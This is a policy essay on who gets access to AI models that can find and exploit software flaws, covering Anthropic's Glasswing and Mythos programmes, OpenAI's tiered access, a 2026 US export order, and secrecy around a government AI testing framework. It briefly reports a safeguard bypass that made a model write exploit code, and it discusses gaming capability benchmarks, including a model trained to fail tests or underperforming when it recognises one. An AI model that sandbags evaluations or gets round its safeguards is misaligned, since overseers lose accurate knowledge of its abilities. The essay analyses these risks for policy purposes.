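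Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that "almost none" of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Few had been patched by May partly because many maintainers had received their reports only weeks earlier. The gap between findings and fixes was still wide in late summer, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger. Of 26,153 findings, maintainers had fixed 202 and received another 2,096 that had no confirmed fix. Anthropic had withdrawn 245.

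Garrity also compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic claimed 421 patched findings on its dashboard, more than twice the number in the ledger. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, so he has some incentive to find fault with a free source, but anyone can repeat his counts. They cover only what Anthropic reported to outside projects. Partners repairing their own products did better, and Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws.

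According to the May update, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. A stronger model does little for a defender who has no one to make the repairs, so a plan that grants access should also pay for staff.

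### Identity checks instead of invitations

OpenAI had started a programme for defenders two months before Glasswing, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI expanded the programme to what it said were thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, to those in the highest tier.

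OpenAI said it wanted to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn’t" and would rely on objective criteria such as identity checks. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* quotes a blunter version, in which the company doubts that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI did not name Anthropic, but the timing left little doubt that Anthropic was the target.

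This was a fair criticism of Glasswing as it stood in April. It also applies to the most restricted tier of OpenAI's programme, since OpenAI also picks the users for its most dangerous models. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes an invitation-only tier for researchers who need the most permissive features. In May OpenAI put GPT-5.5-Cyber into a limited preview, and in September it kept GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

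An identity check shows who someone is but not what they intend to do, and a thief can take over a verified account. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its current programme, that asking applicants for identification and a professional purpose will not prevent all misuse, so it also monitors how people use the model. Users in the highest tier may have to let OpenAI keep records of their work, which could be difficult for a bank or hospital whose code is stored alongside confidential data.

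By the autumn Anthropic had gone a long way towards open applications. On 6 October it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
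| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The evidence requirements are specific enough that a firm can make a good guess at whether it will get in, which nobody could have done in April. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a client reference or redacted report from the past 12 months. Anthropic runs a parallel programme for life scientists who want to use the biological abilities of its latest restricted model, Mythos 5.2.

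The rules are weaker on refusals. An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still makes the decision. The company reviews Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". A foreign power grid operator might reasonably want to know whether US officials can veto its application and on what grounds, but the rules do not specify either.

### Borrowing from software disclosure

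Much of the debate over access draws on *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the software industry's custom for handling newly found flaws. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software.
2. The maintainer confirms it and writes a patch.
3. If the two can't agree, or if the flaw affects many products, a coordinator can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which dates from the late 1980s.
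4. The finder publishes the details after a deadline. The usual convention, which Anthropic follows, is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

The deadline gives the maintainer time to act and a reason to do so promptly. Before these rules existed, some researchers published flaws immediately, and some companies denied the flaws or treated the researchers as criminals.

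Four employees of the American cable company Comcast (Vaibhav Garg, Elizabeth Chernow, Jayati Dev and Noopur Davis) want a similar custom for AI. They call it Responsible Advanced Access. Their paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, argues that a public framework should answer five questions:

- *Who is eligible?* They favour organisations whose disruption would threaten security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology is likely to yield especially useful findings. The criteria and the application process should be public.
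- *What must participants do?* They should keep the model secure, test in a structured way and share what they learn.
- *In what order do they get access?* Access should widen in phases, so that repairs can begin before the capability spreads.
- *Who coordinates?* The authors point to existing bodies in which government and industry already meet.
- *Who defines the rules?* There should be terms of use, a definition of misuse, and penalties that everyone knows in advance.

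Comcast runs a large communications network and would probably qualify under the first answer. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since defenders should protect communications networks, but smaller organisations should help draft the criteria. The answer to the fifth question is also incomplete, because it lists what the rules should contain but doesn't settle who would write them. The authors want to avoid new licensing, so a developer that disliked the rules could presumably ignore them.

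The comparison with disclosure fails in several ways. The maintainer is the obvious first recipient of a report about a software flaw, because only the maintainer can fix the flaw at the source. Every defender has some claim to a model that can search almost any software, so there is no obvious one to choose first. The model's recipient can also look for weaknesses in everyone else's products, while the maintainer who receives a flaw report learns only about a weakness in its own.

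Another difference is that a researcher who finds a flaw can make a reluctant company act by threatening to publish it, while an organisation that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away has nothing to threaten them with. Disclosure also ends once the patch is out and the details are public, but questions about access return with every stronger model.

Disclosing security flaws has also raised problems of access when a flaw affected many companies at once. Researchers reported Meltdown and Spectre, two serious weaknesses in computer processors, to chip makers in June 2017. The largest technology companies had months to prepare. Many smaller cloud providers and the OpenBSD project found out along with the public in January 2018, and Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team either. The disclosure custom had deadlines and coordinators but no public rule about whom to tell early,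 so AI developers would need to write their own.

### Matching access to the danger

*Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that developers set access according to how dangerous a capability is. For lower-risk tools, they would *promote access* and encourage as many defenders as possible to use them. For medium-risk tools, they would *manage access* by controlling distribution and giving certain defenders priority. For the most dangerous tools, they would *deny access by default* but make exceptions for selected defenders, because attackers may obtain something similar elsewhere.

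A companion memo, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, describes how a developer would apply this approach. The developer tests what the model can do, including what others might build on top of it, and decides what it wants access to achieve. It then ranks defenders by how much society depends on them and how securely they can handle the tool, before deciding whether to promote, manage or deny access.

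These two criteria can conflict. A small water company may be essential to its town but have only one part-time computer technician, so ranking by ability to handle the tool safely would put it near the back, behind banks that already defend themselves well. The memo's remedy is for government to pay for grants, training and direct services. This seems right, though it makes the scheme depend on money the developer doesn't control. IAPS also leaves the ranking to the developer.

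*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, proposes turning Glasswing into an industry-wide body with its own board and funding, so that no single company makes the decision. Drawing on the nuclear industry's self-regulator and other examples, it argues that such a body needs expert assessment, broad membership, real consequences for companies that stay out, and backing from a regulator, insurer or court. A company that joined and then broke the rules could face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving the public.

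The essay treats Glasswing mainly as a way to vet models, although the partners' job was to secure software. Its suggestions would still suit access decisions, and Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be ideal for running the work in the medium term. The main danger, as the essay notes, is that a badly designed body could become a cartel that makes competitors beg for permission. If the largest users of Mythos filled the board, they would decide whether their rivals could have it.

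### How biology vets people and laboratories

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the US select agent programme, which controls about 60 germs and toxins. The list is public, and the government publishes proposed changes for comment.

A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register, name an official responsible for compliance, submit a security plan and accept inspections. Registration lasts up to three years. Each person who will have access must pass an FBI check. Federal law lists the grounds for exclusion, which include serious criminal convictions and, for most non-residents, citizenship of a country the United States designates as a sponsor of terrorism. The laboratory needs approval before it sends an agent to another laboratory, and it must monitor whether staff who work with the most dangerous agents remain suitable.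 A person or laboratory that the government turns down can appeal.

The government publishes the rules and totals but not which laboratory holds what, so outsiders can judge whether the conditions are fair without learning where anthrax could be stolen.

The programme's record is mixed. Congress tightened it in 2002, after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists and killed five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was an Army scientist who worked with anthrax in the kind of laboratory that the programme approves. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army site in Utah had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade, because its staff believed they had killed it. Vetting can keep out some dangerous people, but it does little to prevent mistakes by the people it approves.

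AI developers could copy several features directly: grounds for exclusion that Congress has debated, approval that expires, a named responsible person, and an appeal. The most important feature may be that a laboratory does not need permission from a competitor or supplier.

The scale would be harder to match. The programme covers a few hundred laboratories and several thousand people, and the FBI could not easily check everyone at the hundreds of thousands of organisations that Anthropic has in mind. However, a developer can see each request to the model and cut off a user at once, which a germ bank cannot do. Light checks on entry followed by close monitoring are therefore more reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers than for a vial of anthrax, at least in the lower tiers.

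### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it.

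According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

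The only legal basis the statement mentions is an export control directive and "national security authorities". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm note, describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law can apply to people inside the country because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export, known as a *deemed export*. The department's regulations also let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, which is probably what it did here, though the public statements do not confirm it.

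Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

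If that is accurate, the order withdrew a product because it could do what its competitors' products already did. But Anthropic was defending its own model, and the government, which gave little public explanation, may have had information that it didn't share. Paubox quotes Lutnick as writing that the department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and Fortune (2026) reports that he described the aim as "alignment" with US interests. "Approve" is an odd word to use, because the administration's executive order, issued earlier that month, disclaims any mandatory licensing.

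On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic was still talking to officials about restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, including the foreign ones.

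Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, a large allocation of computing power for testing, and quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards. Some of these commitments may be valuable, but Anthropic made them while the government was deciding whether to let it sell its main product. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

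The order was also poorly suited to its apparent purpose. If people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let the American criminal keep using the model while denying it to a security engineer in an allied country.

### Favouritism, exclusion and the need for speed

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products, had access from the start. A rival outside the programme would have had a weaker pitch to customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners in the programme and also sold the model to other participants through their cloud services. None of this shows that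 Anthropic meant to favour anyone, and these companies maintain software that billions of people use. But in April Anthropic had published no selection criteria that it could have used to answer a suspicion of favouritism.

Open-source maintainers could apply for access to the model, and Anthropic scanned many of their projects for free, which weakens the usual complaint that they were shut out. Their trouble was that reports arrived faster than volunteers could handle them. They might have benefited more from a say in the pace of the reports than from access to the model.

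Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that Anthropic brought in no civil-society group or labour union. Outsiders can't fully confirm this, because the company did not name the 40 additional organisations. A union has no obvious use for a hacking tool, and giving it one would add risk, but it has a reasonable claim to help decide whether hospitals get access before banks. A plan can give many groups influence over the criteria while limiting access to the model to a few.

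Foreign organisations have the strongest complaint. They waited two months for a place in Glasswing, and ten days after the June expansion their staff were barred from the newest models because of their nationality. They had no vote in the United States and no published procedure for objecting.

Anthropic's main defence is that it had little time. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so a long public application process would have taken months that defenders needed for repairs. A small group is also easier to watch and less likely to leak. These reasons justify quickly inviting a few large software makers, but not keeping the criteria private, since attackers learn nothing useful from a brief description of how a company ranks water suppliers. The case for withholding some participants' names is stronger, because thieves who want the model may target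 them. The select agent programme withholds its laboratories' names for a similar reason.

The government can make the same argument about June. If the bypass was as serious as officials apparently feared, waiting a week for a hearing could have been disastrous. An emergency power can allow for that by letting an order take effect at once but lapse after a week or two unless officials give written reasons and an independent reviewer agrees with them. Officials could show the reviewer classified evidence in private.

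Both companies now want a more regular process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying that case-by-case government access should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is a good standard, but Anthropic's own selection of partners in April would not have met it.

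### A checklist for an access rule

1. Can an organisation read the criteria and predict whether it will qualify?
2. Can anyone apply, or only those the developer already knows?
3. Does the test for exclusion match the danger? A record of computer crime is relevant to misuse of a hacking tool. Nationality alone is a poor guide.
4. Would the results be enough? If a patch or a warning meets the need, the user may not need the model.
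5. Who will repair what the users find, and who pays when they are volunteers or a small public body?
6. Who makes the decision, and do they compete with the applicants or sell to them? If a government takes part, can it veto an applicant, and on what grounds?
7. What must users do to keep the model secure, who monitors them, and what happens if they misuse it?
8. Does a refusal or withdrawal come with written reasons, and can someone other than the original decision-maker overturn it by a fixed date?
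9. When does the permission or the restriction expire?
10. Will the public learn how many organisations applied, how many were refused, and which sectors and countries they came from?

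## Separating what must stay secret from what can be published

An AI company can safely publish its rules for access to a hacking model, but not the unpatched security flaws the model has found. A plan for a sensitive capability contains both kinds of material, often in the same document, and withholding the whole document is easier than reviewing it line by line. The White House has so far withheld its entire framework for reviewing frontier models before their release. American nuclear secrecy and a dispute over two bird flu papers show what can go wrong when officials keep too much secret or have no safe way to share material that only some people should see.

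### Reasons for secrecy, and a test for each

The most serious reason to keep information secret is that someone could use it to do harm. This reason applies only while the information would let readers do harm that they couldn't do without it. For example, it applies to a working attack on a browser flaw until most users have installed the fix. Saying that a model is good at attacking browsers doesn't give readers an attack, so this isn't a reason to keep that statement secret.

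US trade secret law supplies a test for what can be kept secret for its commercial value. The information must be worth money because competitors don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A new training method would usually qualify. Publishing a bad safety result could also cost the company money, but mainly because customers would learn the truth about the product, which is a reason to publish it.

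Intelligence agencies protect their sources and methods. Suppose American officials learn, by reading a foreign group's messages, that the group plans to steal a company's AI model. The officials can safely publish a warning only if the group could not work out from it how they knew. They can often avoid revealing their source by telling the company what to do, such as replacing every password on a particular system, without explaining why.

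Officials also keep drafts and internal advice private so that staff will speak frankly. This is reasonable while officials are still deciding. Once they adopt a rule, the people it affects need to be able to read it.

Disclosures that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. A list of companies with early access to a hacking model may reveal little by itself, but an attacker could compare it with a list of power companies to find those without access. Almost any fact could be harmful in some combination, so officials who withhold a fact on these grounds should have to name the combination they fear.

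### American nuclear secrecy since 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a new kind of secret called *Restricted Data*. It covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that it was safe to publish. Unlike other government information, which becomes secret when an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". In principle, a physicist without a security clearance could write a document at home that she could not legally share.

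The definition was so broad that private companies could not build reactors. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let them obtain the information they needed and required the commission to keep reviewing what it could release. The following year, the United States and other countries published a great deal of reactor science at a conference in Geneva, but weapon design stayed secret. Public licensing hearings would have been almost impossible if reactor information had not been released, since neighbours cannot challenge a design they are not allowed to read about.

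In 1979 the government tried to apply the rule to a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had used published sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories to figure out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print his article to criticise nuclear secrecy. The Department of Energy wanted to remove about a fifth of the text. The editors refused, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped publication. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to the bomb. But he reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish.

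The order lasted six months. In that time, a researcher found a more detailed government report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. A computer programmer, Charles Hansen, described the design in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. No higher court decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's own work as secret from birth.

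The case shows how hard it is to keep a secret that outsiders can reconstruct from public material. A born-secret rule for AI would have the same weakness, because many people outside the large companies can study models and some will discover dangerous abilities independently. But there is more reason to withhold a working attack on a piece of software than there was to withhold Morland's article. Someone who understood the article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium and a very large industrial effort to build a bomb, whereas someone with the attack needs only a computer. The reason to withhold the attack usually lasts only until people have repaired the software.

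In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the United States had never announced. She also began opening files on experiments in which government-backed doctors had exposed people to radiation, including 18 patients injected with plutonium in the 1940s. For reasons unrelated to bombs, a 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memo had told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

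Openness has also depended on who was in office. In 2010 the US government published the size of its nuclear stockpile, which was 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. The first Trump administration stopped releasing the figure, and the Biden administration resumed. If the number was safe to publish in 2010, it is hard to see why it would have been dangerous in 2019. Similar reversals are likely under any plan that leaves publication to each new set of officials.

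### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper on the bird flu virus H5N1 to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed well over half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Each team had made a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

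The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice, and in December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would get them privately. The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals held the papers back while the government tried to arrange private access.

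Nobody managed to arrange restricted sharing in time. It would have required deciding which scientists in which countries qualified and how to stop them from passing the details on. In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 experts in Geneva, mostly flu researchers and public health officials. They concluded that no practical system was available, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

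On 30 March the board reversed its advice after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The members had new evidence that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Fouchier had also made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the officials who planned the meeting had chosen speakers and topics likely to produce that result.

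The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. *Nature* published its paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong, since the papers had changed, the members had learned more, and six of them still objected to one paper. But the lack of a working channel for restricted sharing made it much harder to choose anything between full publication and none. The board's review also came very late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and editors and referees had read the manuscripts. The government later moved the first review to the funding stage, under the biology policies that began in 2012.

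An AI developer needs to decide before release week who may see its test records. It should choose the reviewers, agree contracts with them and set up a secure place for them to read the records before it has anything dangerous to show.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the hacking ability of AI models. The process had to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting other officials.

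The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model "to other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days come before release to these partners, not before public release as news reports often say, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else.

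The same section rules out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves American medicines. Both the May draft and the final order ruled out that approach.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require secrecy for the framework. Its framework provisions mention confidentiality only to protect developers' models while the government has them. Officials still kept the whole framework private. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House called the framework final on 3 August without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start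 using it. Officials briefed invited companies the next day. Those left out did not know what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials also told the companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework. People in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. A month later, Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A large company can ask its contacts in Washington what the government expects, while a small one may not know to ask whether its model is covered.

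### Four months of requests for the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group critical of the administration, asked for the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them, without any law authorising it to do so. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported a week later that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for the framework to be published. CBS News found that it was still private on 10 September. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, though neither side had to disclose the results or even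 that the review took place.

The White House science office released the first records, totaling 132 pages, in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything was blacked out apart from the names of two officials. The government and Protect Democracy then reached an agreement on producing documents, and the group narrowed its request.

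On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the remaining records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, describes the government's list of what it withheld:

| Record | Length | Reasons the government gave |
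|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal advice |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal advice, including discussions with government lawyers |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential business information |

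The government's strongest claim for withholding a record is probably for the draft order, since it is a draft and includes legal discussion. But the government also identified it as the record that covers the framework's legal authority. If a court accepts the claim, the public will have no document explaining that authority unless officials write one for publication.

The partners' names come from customer lists that the laboratories gave the government in confidence, and publishing them could also help thieves choose a target. The government could still publish how many partners it cleared and in which sectors. The selection dates are useful too, because they show that the earliest choices can't have followed the final rules. Officials began selecting partners five weeks before the framework was finished, the day before they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations.

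The claim that all seven pages of the framework can be withheld is the hardest to defend. The public order already describes much of what the framework must contain, and the law requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the secret part. Courts have also held that an agency can't use the exemption for internal advice to hide a rule it has adopted. The government could reply that a voluntary framework isn't a rule in that sense, and that even short passages would reveal what the NSA is looking for. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims, and there was no known release of the framework as of early December.

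An earlier remark by a White House spokesperson seems to weaken the national security claim, though it does not refute it. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the spokesperson said the government would not share material with everyone merely because it was unclassified. This suggests that at least some of the material was unclassified in September. If so, the government withheld that material because it preferred to keep it private.

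The government has published a comparable document before. Since at least 2010, officials have had a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw that American agencies have found or keep it secret for spying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the document describing the procedure and received a heavily redacted copy. In November 2017 the White House voluntarily published a full charter that lists the agencies involved and the criteria they use. Individual decisions stayed classified. Outsiders can now debate whether the criteria are right, which they can't do with the AI framework, though they still can't check whether officials apply the criteria well.

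Some defenders of the secrecy think there is little to disclose. Semafor's commentary suggests that nobody has a finished method for judging models yet, so the government isn't hiding one. That may well be true, but admitting that the testing is basic would still be useful, because a hospital that assumes the NSA has judged a model safe may take fewer precautions of its own.

### Would publishing the threshold make it easier to game?

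The best general argument for a secret benchmark is that developers or attackers could exploit knowledge of it. That risk depends on what the government publishes, which could be a written definition (such as "can attack well-defended systems without human help"), the exact passing score, or the test tasks.

A developer that had the tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving its other hacking abilities intact. One that knew only the threshold score could keep testing different versions and submit one that scored just below it. The written definition gives developers much less opportunity to cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic have published definitions of this kind for their own thresholds, so attackers already have access to whatever help they provide.

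Keeping the framework from the public also does little to stop developers from gaming it. Developers have the most reason to game it, yet the order lets officials share their assessments with them, and invited companies have heard the framework explained. Outside researchers, who might notice the gaming, know much less about the framework.

Car safety shows that a public test can work. HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a copy of an Associated Press report, describes how government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data and set national standards. Manufacturers design their cars to do well in these tests, which makes the cars safer as long as the tests resemble real crashes.

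Car emissions testing shows how a company can cheat a predictable test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced pollution only while it was running. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving and comparing them with the limit, which they could do because the limit was public. Regulators responded by adding less predictable tests and kept the limit public.

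An AI benchmark could follow the same pattern, with a public definition and hidden tasks that the testers change regularly. The tasks need to be hidden because a model may already have seen the answers to published ones. OpenAI suspected this of Astra for some answers to one published test, and wrote a new test. Evaluators should also check whether a model performs worse when it recognises a test, whereas Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests and performed better in them.

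Foreign governments are a more difficult problem than criminals. If the NSA set its threshold by whether a model could break into a certain kind of military network, the passing score might reveal that American officials considered that network vulnerable. The tasks might also reveal techniques the NSA itself uses. These are good reasons to classify parts of the benchmark, but not a plain description of what counts as a covered model. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials should publish such definitions and criteria while restricting the details that could help an attacker.

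### Three tiers for a cyber plan

A plan could sort its material into three tiers. Anyone can read the *public* tier. The second tier is for *vetted reviewers*, outsiders who have passed a check and agreed to protect what they see, such as independent evaluators, the makers of affected software and technical staff working for legislators. The *classified* tier is for people who have a government security clearance and need the information.

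The table sorts ten items from an imagined plan for a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

| Item | Tier | Reason | When more people see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the capability threshold | Public | Developers need to know whether the plan covers them, and the definition contains no attack | At once |
| Which models were tested, by whom, and the overall results | Public | Defenders can judge the danger without seeing the tasks | By the day of release |
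| Criteria for early access, and how to appeal | Public | Applicants can't check a decision against rules they haven't read | Before applications open |
| The final decision on release, with reasons | Public | Citizens and legislators need it to hold the decision-maker to account | On the day of the decision |
| Test tasks and answers | Vetted reviewers | A developer could train its model on them | When testers stop using them |
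| Records of the model's attacks and of ways round its safeguards | Vetted reviewers | Readers could copy the methods | When the methods no longer work |
| Unrepaired software flaws | Vetted reviewers: only the maker of each product and a coordinator | Attackers could use them | After the repair, or at a fixed deadline |
| Names of organisations with early access | Vetted reviewers; public totals by sector | Thieves might target them | At general release, unless an organisation shows a particular risk |
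| Results against military networks | Classified | An enemy could learn which networks are weak | When the weakness is gone, after a review |
| Intelligence on attempts to steal the model | Classified | Publication could expose a source | After a review at a fixed date |

Unrepaired software flaws are the most dangerous item while they remain open, but classifying a flaw could prevent the one person able to fix it from hearing about it. Most people who repair software have no clearance, and many are volunteers in other countries.

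Whether to publish the names of early users is harder to decide. Secrecy protects small organisations from thieves, but keeping all the names secret permanently would make favouritism very difficult to detect. Under the plan, reviewers therefore see the full list immediately, and the public sees most of it later.

Officials used something close to these tiers on 2 December 2026. AI companies had privately told the US government about weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects data online. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other bodies then announced that the discoveries existed but said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to stronger encryption immediately, and listed methods to remove.

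This division was sensible because readers learned what to do without learning how to break anything. But the agencies also withheld some facts that seem safe to share. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an official would not name the companies and that the significance of their findings was unclear. Outside cryptographers therefore could not check the assurance about the threat. The agencies could have let a few independent cryptographers read the findings and state publicly whether they agreed. They could also have set a date for publishing the details.

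### Preventing too much secrecy

Officials have an incentive to withhold more than they should. They may lose their jobs or face prosecution for releasing a dangerous document, but they rarely suffer for withholding a harmless one. The usual safeguard is to let a judge or another outsider decide, but this fails if the outsider doesn't read the document. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force claimed that the report would reveal military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted the claim without looking at it. When the families read the report about half a century later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and very little about secret equipment.

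Companies have a similar incentive to label information a trade secret. Operators who fracture rock to extract oil and gas disclose their chemicals in a public registry, but many states let them withhold ingredients as confidential. The US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that more than 70% of the disclosures it examined left out at least one ingredient on these grounds. Some of the recipes surely had commercial value, but neighbours who wanted to test their well water often couldn't find out which chemicals to look for.

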